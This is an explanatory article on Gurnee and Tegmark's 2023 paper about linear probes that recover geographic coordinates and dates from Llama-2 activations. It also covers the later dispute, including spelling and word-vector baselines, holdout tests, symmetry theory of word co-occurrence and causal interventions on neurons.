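# Gurnee and Tegmark's "Language Models Represent Space and Time" and the dispute over what it showed

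## The 2023 experiment and what its authors claimed

A large language model is a program that learns, from a large body of text, to predict which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Nobody gives it a map, a calendar, or any experience of the places and people in the text. Researchers disagree about what this training produces. Some hold that the model learns an enormous collection of correlations between words and nothing more coherent. Others think that predicting text well pushes the model towards a compact internal picture of what the text is about, which they call a world model. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) took the second idea literally and tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta.

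The experiment was inspired by Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li's team could read the state of the board from the network's internal activations, and Gurnee and Tegmark looked for something similar in models trained on ordinary text.

### Activations, probes and two senses of "world model"

Llama-2 is a transformer, a network built as a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. An activation here means the list at one layer for one token. The list has 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and 8,192 in the largest, which has 70 billion. The entries aren't labeled, so a researcher has to search an activation to find out whether it holds,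 for example, the latitude of Cairo.

The usual tool is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations for many places of known latitude and fits a regression that predicts latitude as a weighted sum of the entries. The language model itself stays as it was. The probe has to be simple, because a complicated one could work latitude out from scattered clues on its own, and its success would then reveal little about the model. The score is usually R², the share of the variation in latitude that the predictions account for:

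R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

A good score shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers carry out a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and check whether the output changes as the proposed representation predicts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When Radford's team fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text.

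Li and two colleagues, all from the Othello-GPT group, wrote their paper because they had seen heated conversations about world models in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Their minimal definition of a world model requires a simple function from the network's internal state to a simplified image of the world, such that φ(w) = g(f(α(w))). Here w is the state of the world, α is the process that turns it into input data, f is the network up to the layer in question, g is the probe, and φ is the simplification, for instance "the latitude and longitude of this place".

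This is the weak sense of "world model", in which somebody can read the state of what the text describes from the activations. A probe can test only for this weak sense. In the strong sense, the system also updates this internal state and uses it to predict and infer. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had something like the strong sense in mind when he suggested that people carry small-scale models of reality that they use to anticipate events. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, a world model likewise covers the effects of actions as well as the current state.

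### How the experiment worked

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets of names, three for space and three for time. The world dataset has 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Each had at least 5,000 page views over three years, a rough sign that its name would appear in a language model's training data. A second dataset has 29,997 places in the United States, including counties, zip codes and colleges, and a third has 19,838 locations in New York City, such as schools, bridges and public housing. The time datasets cover 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. The probe's target was the year of death for a person, the release date for an artwork and the publication date for a headline.

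Gurnee and Tegmark designed some of their data preparation to prevent misleadingly high scores. They put all works by the same creator in either the probe's training data or its test data, and did the same with buildings in the same New York complex. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They reordered these, for example to "Iowa's Dallas County", so that they would not be probing on the name of a region. This does not fully solve the problem, because a transformer carries information forward from earlier tokens. The activation at "County" can still contain information from "Iowa", so for those names the input itself included part of the location.

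They then ran every name through the model and saved the activation at its last token, the first point at which the model has read the whole name. They did this at every layer. For n names and activations with d entries, one layer yields a table A with n rows and d columns. The true answers form a second table, Y, with two columns for latitude and longitude or one for time. Ridge regression finds the weights W that connect the two:

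Ŵ = argmin over W of ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared error of the predictions AW. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets how heavily. I is the identity matrix, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The penalty matters because a probe on the largest model has 8,192 weights for each coordinate and is trained on only tens of thousands of names, so it could otherwise memorize many of them. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by cross-validation within the training data and scored the finished probe on names left out of that data.

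Besides R², Gurnee and Tegmark reported a measure they devised, called proximity error. For each name, it is the fraction of all entities whose predicted positions are closer to the name's true location than its own predicted position is. Random predictions would score about 0.5, and lower is better. The two added this measure because distance alone is misleading. An error of 500 km matters far more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

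### What the probes recovered

Gurnee and Tegmark report these R² scores for activations 60% of the way through each model. The last column gives the scores for a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-70b | 70b, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
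| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Artworks | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

A score of 0.911 is high, but it still leaves a typical error of roughly 30% of the standard deviation of the places' coordinates, since the typical error is the square root of the unexplained variance. Predictions with errors that size arrange the continents correctly but put some coastal cities well out to sea. For New York, the typical error is about 80% of the standard deviation, hardly better than guessing the middle of the city every time. For headlines, if they were spread evenly over the period, the typical error would be about a year and a half.

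In every dataset the scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. This fits earlier work on factual recall, which concluded that language models retrieve information about a subject in the early and middle layers, typically at the last token of the subject's name. Larger models also scored higher throughout. The gain from 13 to 70 billion parameters was proportionally largest for New York, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as a hint that big enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

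Gurnee and Tegmark also probed Pythia, an older family of open models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the probes performed much worse than on Llama-2. They suspected this was because Pythia was trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2. They did not isolate the effect of training text from the other differences between the two families.

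The nonlinear probes could have picked up curved or tangled arrangements that a linear probe would miss, but they never raised R² by more than 0.02 in any model or dataset, and in several cases they did worse. Gurnee and Tegmark called this strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that the two are linearly decodable. The second claim is safer, because a probe's success doesn't show how the model itself uses the information.

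As a further check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained new probes on only the directions along which the activations vary most, which cut the number of weights by a factor of a hundred or more. With few directions, the predictions were already in nearly the right order, but a high R², which also depends on the actual values, required many more. They inferred that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe uses its extra weights to convert those coordinates into degrees and dates.

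Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name, or a hint that the place was in New York, barely changed the scores. So the model produces whatever the probe reads without being asked for it. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected, and writing names in capitals lowered them somewhat less. For headlines, reading the activation at an added full stop clearly improved the scores, which suggests that the model gathers a summary of the sentence there. The abstract's phrase "robust to prompting variations" is fair for sensible prompts but too strong for noisy ones.

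The model could still have represented latitude one way for cities and an unrelated way for lakes, with the probe learning both. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of entity out of the probe's training data and then predicted its locations or dates. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the proximity error on world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, and for historical figures it stayed at 0.149. They named artworks as the exception, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. Songs, films and books are spread differently over the decades, and the predicted dates were still in roughly the right order, so the probe seems to have shifted a whole category earlier or later. The error on headlines also rose noticeably, from 0.144 to 0.219.

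The test was limited because Gurnee and Tegmark never excluded from training any type that made up most of a dataset, such as populated places or songs. They therefore didn't test whether a probe trained only on lakes and buildings could locate cities. Within that limit, the result favors a shared representation, at least for space.

### From "literal world models" to "basic ingredients"

The first version of the paper appeared on 3 October 2023, and Gurnee and Tegmark announced it on X. Tegmark wrote that language models are not mere "stochastic parrots", the critics' name for systems that recombine text without understanding it, and that "Llama-2 contains a detailed model of the world, quite literally". On 4 October, Gurnee wrote of "finding a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2". The original abstract ended with the view that the models learn "not merely superficial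 statistics, but literal world models". The blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces Gurnee's post and the abstract.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted that last phrase in *muddles about models*, his reply the same month. By then the paper had drawn 1.6 million views on X. Marcus had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with the argument. He wrote that finding that something correlates with location does not show that it represents location, and that researchers had long known that much simpler methods recover rough geography from text. He also passed on a test from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The paper's map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic, and Davis proposed asking the model how far one of them is from a city that the map places correctly. If the answer does not reflect the misplaced position,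 the model is not using the map.

Davis was asking for a world model in the strong sense, and the R² scores don't show that the models have one. But his test also has a problem. The positions on the map are the probe's estimates, so a city in the ocean may be the regression's mistake, and a correct distance from the model would then prove little either way. The the same problem affects his complaint that the map runs from −180 to 180 degrees of longitude without joining up at the ends. Gurnee and Tegmark chose those labels, and a linear probe cannot bend them into a circle.

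Gurnee and Tegmark changed the opening and closing of their abstract for the version they presented at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. They had originally contrasted "superficial statistics" with "a coherent model of the data generating process". In the published version, they contrast "superficial statistics" with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world". They also weakened their conclusion, acknowledging that "further investigation is needed" and concluding that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". The sentences in between, which summarize the findings on the datasets, the linear representations and the transfer between entity types, are unchanged.

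In the body of the published paper, Gurnee and Tegmark write even more plainly that the representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right". They "conjecture, but do not show" that such a model underlies the representations and that Llama-2 uses it for inference and prediction. But they kept some stronger claims. The introduction still includes the phrase "an actual map of the world", and they claim that a few individual neurons that respond to place or date are very strong evidence that the model uses these features.

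Even the reduced claim is slightly stronger than Li and colleagues would later accept. They count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could extract the same information directly from the input data, and they judged that Gurnee and Tegmark's finding would need more work to meet this standard. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves doubted that the model represents places by latitude and longitude. They guessed that it uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and stores each place as a blend of the nearest points. They also suggested searching training checkpoints for a moment when separate features for being in particular places settle into a coherent geometry. This assumes that the features do settle, but a probe trained on true coordinates could produce a passable world map from separate country features alone.

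## Do the probes read a map, or only countries and centuries?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves. They expected Llama-2 to have a yes/no feature for each country, such as a direction in its activations that is active only for places in France. These features need not encode where any country is. But a probe trained on true latitudes can weight each country's feature by the average latitude of places in that country and add up the results. If another probe does the same with longitude, every place will be put at the center of its country, and the plotted predictions will look like a map of the world. The model would have stored only which country each place is in, and the geography would come from the coordinates used to train the probes. The same could happen with time, with centuries or decades in place of countries.

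A small example shows how high such a probe can score. Suppose there are six towns, two in each of three countries, at latitudes 58 and 62, 43 and 47, and 8 and 12. The probe predicts the country's mean for each town, which is 60, 45 or 10. Every prediction is wrong by 2 degrees, so the squared errors add up to 6 × 2² = 24. The mean of all six latitudes is 38.3, and the squared deviations from it add up to about 2,657. Therefore:

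R² = 1 − 24 / 2,657 ≈ 0.99

The probe's predictions don't indicate which of a country's two towns is further north, but its score is nearly perfect because almost all the variation in latitude is between countries.

The same is true of real places. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, predicted each place in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset to be at the average position of its true country. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark got from the largest Llama-2 model. A model with an accurate map would also score close to 1, so this result isn't evidence that the model lacks a map, but it does mean that we can't use a high R² to choose between the two explanations.

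### Leaving out whole countries

Gurnee and Tegmark used block holdouts to distinguish between the two possibilities. They trained a probe without any places from one country, used it to predict where that country's places are, and repeated this for other countries. If the country features were completely unrelated to each other, the probe should fail badly, because the missing country's feature would never be active during training. Ridge regression would leave that feature's weight at zero, and the probe would put all of the country's places at the same default position. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. The table gives the average proximity error for Llama-2-70b, where 0.5 is chance and lower is better.

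| Dataset | Block | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Artworks | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For countries, the error more than doubled but stayed far below chance. For New York boroughs, it came close to chance. The errors for time hardly changed, but this is a fairly easy test, because a probe trained without the fifteenth century is still trained on the fourteenth and sixteenth, and someone who died in 1450 has a lot in common with people from both.

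Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for the missing countries and found that the probe generally put a country in the right direction from the center of the training data, but not in the right position. They concluded that the probe was reading features the model had learned, and had memorized only how to convert them into degrees. They drew the same conclusion from their probes on the principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), arguing that space and time must account for enough of the variation to appear among the top dozen.

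They called the holdout result only "weak evidence", because the model could also have yes/no features for regions that cross national borders. Suppose the two northern countries in the example above are both in Europe and the model has a feature for being in Europe. A probe trained without the country at 45 degrees would learn from the country at 60 that European places are further north than average. It would then move the missing country north, the correct direction, but its training data would not determine how far. Gurnee and Tegmark observed this pattern.

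The principal components also don't show whether the probes read a map or only countries. Barenholtz found that country membership alone accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the variation in the activations for places, so country labels would also appear among the top components.

### Older and simpler systems

Another way to interpret a probe's score is to compare it with the score the same probe gets on something much simpler than a large language model. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, a newsletter post responding to the 2023 paper, Ruder (2023) called the result "pretty cool" but not very surprising, and asked for comparisons with earlier models. Researchers had been recovering geography from text for years.

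In the best-known early case, *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) took samples from three American newspapers and measured how similar the contexts were in which the names of 50 large US cities appeared. They then arranged the cities on a plane so that those with similar contexts were close together. One axis correlated with true longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. These correlations are weak, but Louwerse and Zwaan never used the true coordinates to arrange the cities, so the layout can't have come from supervision, as it can with a probe.

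A layout of this kind doesn't show which way is north, and it could be a mirror image. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, dealt with this by measuring whether the vector for each of 25 European capitals was closer to the vector for "North" or "South", and for "East" or "West". They used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it. Across eight languages, true latitude accounted for about 24% of the variation in the resulting north–south scores, and longitude for about 10% in the east–west scores.

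In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) ran the earlier experiment most like Gurnee and Tegmark's. They trained probes on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, and compared Word2Vec, a static word embedding, with five small language models. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, roughly enough to identify the continent but not much more. The larger of two BERT models did slightly better than Word2Vec with a linear probe, but Word2Vec beat all five language models when the probe was a small neural network. They also found that cities in the same country had more similar vectors than cities in different countries (an average similarity of 0.51 against 0.24 in Word2Vec), as one would expect if much of the signal were country membership.

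Gurnee and Tegmark knew this work and replied that most of the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They added that the largest model Liétard's team tested had 345 million parameters, about 200 times fewer than Llama-2-70b. Both points are fair, and the much higher scores for Llama-2 support them. But Gurnee and Tegmark did not test a static embedding on their own data, so their paper left open how close a simpler system would have come to the 0.91.

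### What the spelling of a name predicts

The simplest possible baseline uses only the letters in the name. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. Let T be the target, such as latitude, I the full input to the model, and O some limited description of that input. Then:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

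Var(T) is the total variation in the target, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variation that remains for someone who knows O. The floor is therefore the best R² that anyone could get from the limited description, and the ceiling is the best R² from the full input. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and scores a probe by the share of it that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

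For Gurnee and Tegmark's data, Garg's limited description was a count of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. Garg trained several kinds of regression to predict the coordinates and dates from these counts, using the same names and the same split as the original probes. Locating a city requires knowledge that isn't in its name, so nobody can estimate the true ceiling, and Garg set it to 1.

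| Dataset | Spelling floor | Llama-2 probe R² (7b / 70b) | Share of headroom recovered (7b / 70b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Artworks | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

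A floor of 0.61 for the whole world is surprisingly high. This is probably partly because many names include a region, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and place names in one language tend to share letter patterns. But the probes on Llama-2 closed between 63% and 77% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score for world and US places, so the model adds a lot of information that isn't in the spelling.

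It may contribute nothing for New York. The largest model's score lies within the floor's 95% confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37), and the smallest model's score lies below that interval. Names in that dataset often contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may be better at using such clues. This removes most of the support for Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that big enough models could form detailed maps of cities, and it fits their own result for missing boroughs.

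The shares are approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes them too low, while a better way of reading the spelling would raise the floor and reduce them. More importantly, knowing which country a place is in also counts as information beyond its spelling, so Garg's results show that Llama-2 adds something to the name but can't show that it adds a map.

### Word vectors against Llama-2

Barenholtz's reanalysis addresses this more directly. It uses Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, their division into training and test data, and the same type of probe. But it applies the probe to static word embeddings as well as two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B. For names with several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors.

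Three standard word embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on world places, compared with about 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. On year of death they scored between 0.42 and 0.57, compared with 0.78. (An earlier version of the paper gave scores of up to 0.87 for word vectors, but on only 100 cities.) The words whose vectors best track longitude include British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", which are closer to places further east, and the names of American universities, which are closer to places further west.

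Word vectors reach more than half of Llama-2's R² on places, but they do no better than Garg's spelling baseline. Garg's method, however, could also use nonlinear regressions. Some of what a probe finds in the vectors may therefore be information it could learn from the words in the names alone.

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for the subject of each Wikipedia article. The next table covers the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. The within-country correlation measures how well the predictions order places inside the same country. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

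| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

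The entity vectors match Pythia's R² and come within about 0.11 of Llama-2's. On year of death they reach 0.80, which is too close to Llama-2's 0.82 for the difference to be reliable. These vectors involve no processing of context, so a high R² on a set of names doesn't require anything like a transformer's computation.

The comparison gives the entity vectors two advantages, though. Barenholtz specified which Paris the name referred to, whereas a language model has to work this out, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, as do the datasets. Barenholtz presents them as proof that word associations can be enough to produce such scores, not as a fair competitor to Llama-2.

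The language models do much better on median error. Llama-2 put half the places within 758 km of their true position, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors. Even Pythia, with about the same R² as the entity vectors, had half their median error. This can happen because the language models are usually more accurate but make some very large errors. R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can offset many accurate predictions.

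### Order within countries and centuries

A sharper map could still come from better country labels. On the full test set, Llama-2's within-country correlations were only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz then replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes all order within countries. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. This step also corrects places that the probe had put in the wrong country, so the order within countries may still have some value, but the result shows that getting the country right matters far more to the score.

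The activations contain more local geography than the low correlations suggest. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that a linear function of country membership could predict. A new probe on what remained had an R² of almost zero, as expected, but it ordered places within their countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe was fitted to minimize error over the whole world, so it probably captured differences between countries at the expense of finer ones. Also removing what word vectors could predict reduced the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has information about position within countries that neither country labels nor these word vectors account for, which is the best evidence in the reanalysis against an explanation based on country labels alone.

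Gurnee and Tegmark's US dataset supports the same conclusion. All its places are in one country, and a probe on Llama-2-7b still reached an R² of 0.80. A defender of the label explanation can reply that the model has labels for states, and then for parts of states. But a fine enough hierarchy of labels is hard to distinguish from a coarse map, and Gurnee and Tegmark themselves guess that the model uses something similar to such a hierarchy, a mesh of reference points at several scales. The remaining disagreement is whether the model also arranges these regions relative to one another.

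The label explanation does better with historical figures. Knowing only the century of each death gives an R² of almost exactly 1, and within centuries Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of just 0.12 with the true dates. Removing the century labels raised this only to 0.13. Century labels can't explain Gurnee and Tegmark's scores on artworks, which date from 1950 to 2020, or on headlines, which come from a single decade. Labels for decades or years might explain those scores, but Barenholtz did not reanalyze these datasets.

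### Leaving out whole continents

If the model arranges regions relative to one another, a probe trained on some continents could perhaps place the others. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and every probe failed. Across all the predictions, the probes on Llama-2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the mean. The probes on the entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68.

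Leaving out a continent is a much harsher test than leaving out a country. A missing country usually has neighbors in the training data, so the probe can interpolate between them. Without the Americas, the probe has very few examples from west of the Atlantic coasts of Europe and Africa, and it must extend a straight-line trend far beyond them. Llama-2's median longitude error for the Americas was 152.5 degrees. The probe could fail in this way even if the model had an orderly arrangement of the continents, if that arrangement were curved. The results were sometimes much better where the missing continent's latitudes overlapped with those of other continents. For Asia, Llama-2's median latitude error was 6.5 degrees, compared with 12 for GloVe.

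The language models did slightly better than the static vectors on the equivalent test for time. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left out each in turn. Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors scored below zero. The earliest and latest periods again require extrapolation, but the middle ones don't. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years, and GloVe's was 183.

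Barenholtz concedes that Llama-2's advantage could reflect either a more sophisticated use of word associations or something of a different kind, and does not conclude that language models lack world models. The largest model in the reanalysis has 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the largest Gurnee and Tegmark tested, and bigger models may generalize better to missing continents. Averaging word vectors also ignores word order, so it probably underestimates what word associations can provide. Barenholtz suggests separating the two explanations by testing items whose described location or date conflicts with what their names suggest. Barenholtz also acknowledges that none of these comparisons can show whether a model uses the information a probe finds in it.

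## Where the geometry comes from, and whether models use it

Barenholtz found a good deal of geographic information in plain word vectors. It isn't obvious why counts of neighboring words should produce anything like a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML.

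### From word counts to waves

Their starting point is a table with one entry for every pair of words. Let P(i) be the share of the text that word i makes up, and P(i, j) the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The entry measures the departure from this:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

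Each entry in the table is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they appear together less often. Word2Vec and similar programs in effect compress this table by adjusting the words' vectors until multiplying two of them together gives roughly the entry for that pair.

Now suppose that each word in a group, such as the months or the US states, has a position x in time or space. The symmetry assumption is that

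P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between x(i) and x(j))

where C is a function of the distance alone. January and February should then appear together about as often as June and July, after allowing for how common each month's name is. In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that months and years fit this assumption well, with the association fading roughly exponentially as the gap in time grows. The years of the two world wars are a partial exception, because so many articles discuss them.

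By a standard mathematical result, when every entry in a table depends only on the distance between two evenly spaced points, the table's main patterns are waves. The word vectors consist of these patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. If the association fades gradually with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest. For the months, the first two entries of each vector are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year, so the twelve months lie on a circle. The next two entries complete two cycles per year and are smaller. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. For places, the waves run across a two-dimensional map.

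A linear probe can turn these waves back into a coordinate by adding them together. For a position x between −1 and 1, the sum is:

x = (2/π) (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

If the positions are evenly spread, the first wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first five give 0.89 and the first ten give 0.94. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error ε², as a share of the coordinate's variance, falls with the number of components r roughly as

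ε² ~ r^(−1/D)

where D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few directions put the predictions in nearly the right order, while a high R² required many more.

The evidence for the theory is stronger for dates than for places. States are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues had to compute the predicted patterns numerically. They compared these with the patterns in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. The patterns looked similar, but they were compared only by eye. Karkada and colleagues also left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

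The theory may also explain why Barenholtz's probes failed on missing continents. A sum of waves can follow a straight line across one part of a map and depart from it elsewhere. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar failure with dates. Using commercial models that turn a text into a single vector, they drew an axis from early news articles to late ones. The axis ordered the days in between well but didn't reliably order days outside that range.

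### A circle of months without the months' own counts

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes only from how often the months appear with each other. They set the entry for every pair of months to zero, as if the months had no association with one another, and computed new vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, although "May" was left out when locating the circle because the word has other meanings. The new vectors also reproduced most of the removed associations.

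This was possible because many other words also carry the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. Ten strongly seasonal words, together with the months, were enough to recover the order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year, which affects how likely each word is:

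P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t(i))]

Here t(i) is the word's season, and g is largest when the two times match. After averaging over the year, P(i, j) depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons, which is the symmetry assumption. The seasonal pattern survives resetting the months because it gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, while the reset changes only 144 entries. They expect the same of geography, but they tested only months in this experiment.

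Gurnee and Tegmark's first abstract presented "superficial statistics" and "literal world models" as alternatives. These results undermine that contrast. Any single word count is superficial, but the counts together contain a map, because geography affects what people write about. A program that only compresses the counts will therefore acquire some of that map, so the map in Llama-2 can be real even if the model has not gone beyond statistics. The theory also counts against the simplest form of the country-label explanation, in which the labels are unrelated to each other. If association fades with distance, the vector for France should be closer to Spain's than to Japan's.

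The proofs cover only word vectors, but language models also use context. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. Llama-2 also located places much more accurately than word vectors did, and the theory doesn't explain the difference.

### What Marcus and Davis asked for

The work on word counts partly answers Marcus's objection that correlating with location isn't the same as representing it, because such correlations can contain a map. But his main complaint was about use. He argued that the point of a model is to serve other purposes, such as navigation or robotics, and that a system without a semantic model can't reliably support inferences on new questions.

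Davis meant his distance test to check this, and he was willing to bet at "very long odds" that the model's answers would not reflect the map's misplaced cities. He also proposed simply asking the model whether Newark is off the coast of the United States. Since the misplacement may be an error in the probe, a better test would change the activation and check whether the distances the model gives change to match.

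*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) takes from Harding three conditions for representation that are useful for sorting the evidence. The activation must carry the information, the model must use it, and the activation must be capable of misrepresenting the facts. A successful probe supports the first condition. If removing the information makes the model worse at a task, that supports the second. If correcting the information makes the model better, that supports the third. Davis's test concerns the third condition, since he wanted to know whether a wrong map leads to wrong answers.

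### Neurons for space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark's own evidence that models use the geometry came from single neurons in Llama-2-7b. They searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found some whose activity tracked location or date for every type of entity in their datasets. The activity of one, neuron 3610 in layer 19, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks.

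Gurnee and Tegmark then gave the model prompts stating that a song, film or book "was written in 19", so that the next token would indicate the decade. They fixed the neuron at a series of values and tracked the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade for all three works.

In another experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set a neuron to zero, ran the model on Wikipedia text and listed the ten places where its predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, seven of the ten were codes in the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna, and the other three concerned temperatures or seasons. In the worst case, the loss rose by 2.1, which on the usual logarithmic scale means that the correct token became about eight times less likely. For a second space neuron, the word to be predicted was "Europe" in five of the ten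 cases. The worst cases for the two time neurons were mostly titles of songs and albums.

These experiments show that the neurons affect the output, but a list of the ten worst cases doesn't show how much a neuron matters on average. The results also fit equally well whether the neurons encode coordinates or labels. A neuron that helps predict "Europe" could be a label for Europe, and one that helps with tropical climate codes could be a label for the tropics.

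### Moving a city

Chen, Gan and colleagues took up the criticism in *More than Correlation* (2023), two months after Gurnee and Tegmark's paper. Using two smaller language models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), they trained a probe to predict a city's coordinates. They then adjusted the city's activation in small steps to move the probe's prediction closer to the true location or further from it.

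In the main test, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence saying which country a city is in. After 80 steps away from the true location, its accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points to nearly zero. After 80 steps towards it, accuracy rose by only 0.18 points, though the gain was statistically reliable over 100 repetitions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best possible performance, but the size of the fall implies that it had been right only about half the time, which left plenty of room for a corrected map to help.

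The large fall is also hard to interpret. Steps away from the truth can continue indefinitely, so they can create an activation unlike any the model normally produces. Such an activation may disrupt the model's predictions whether or not the model uses coordinates. The experiment therefore gives some support to Harding's second condition and very little to the third.

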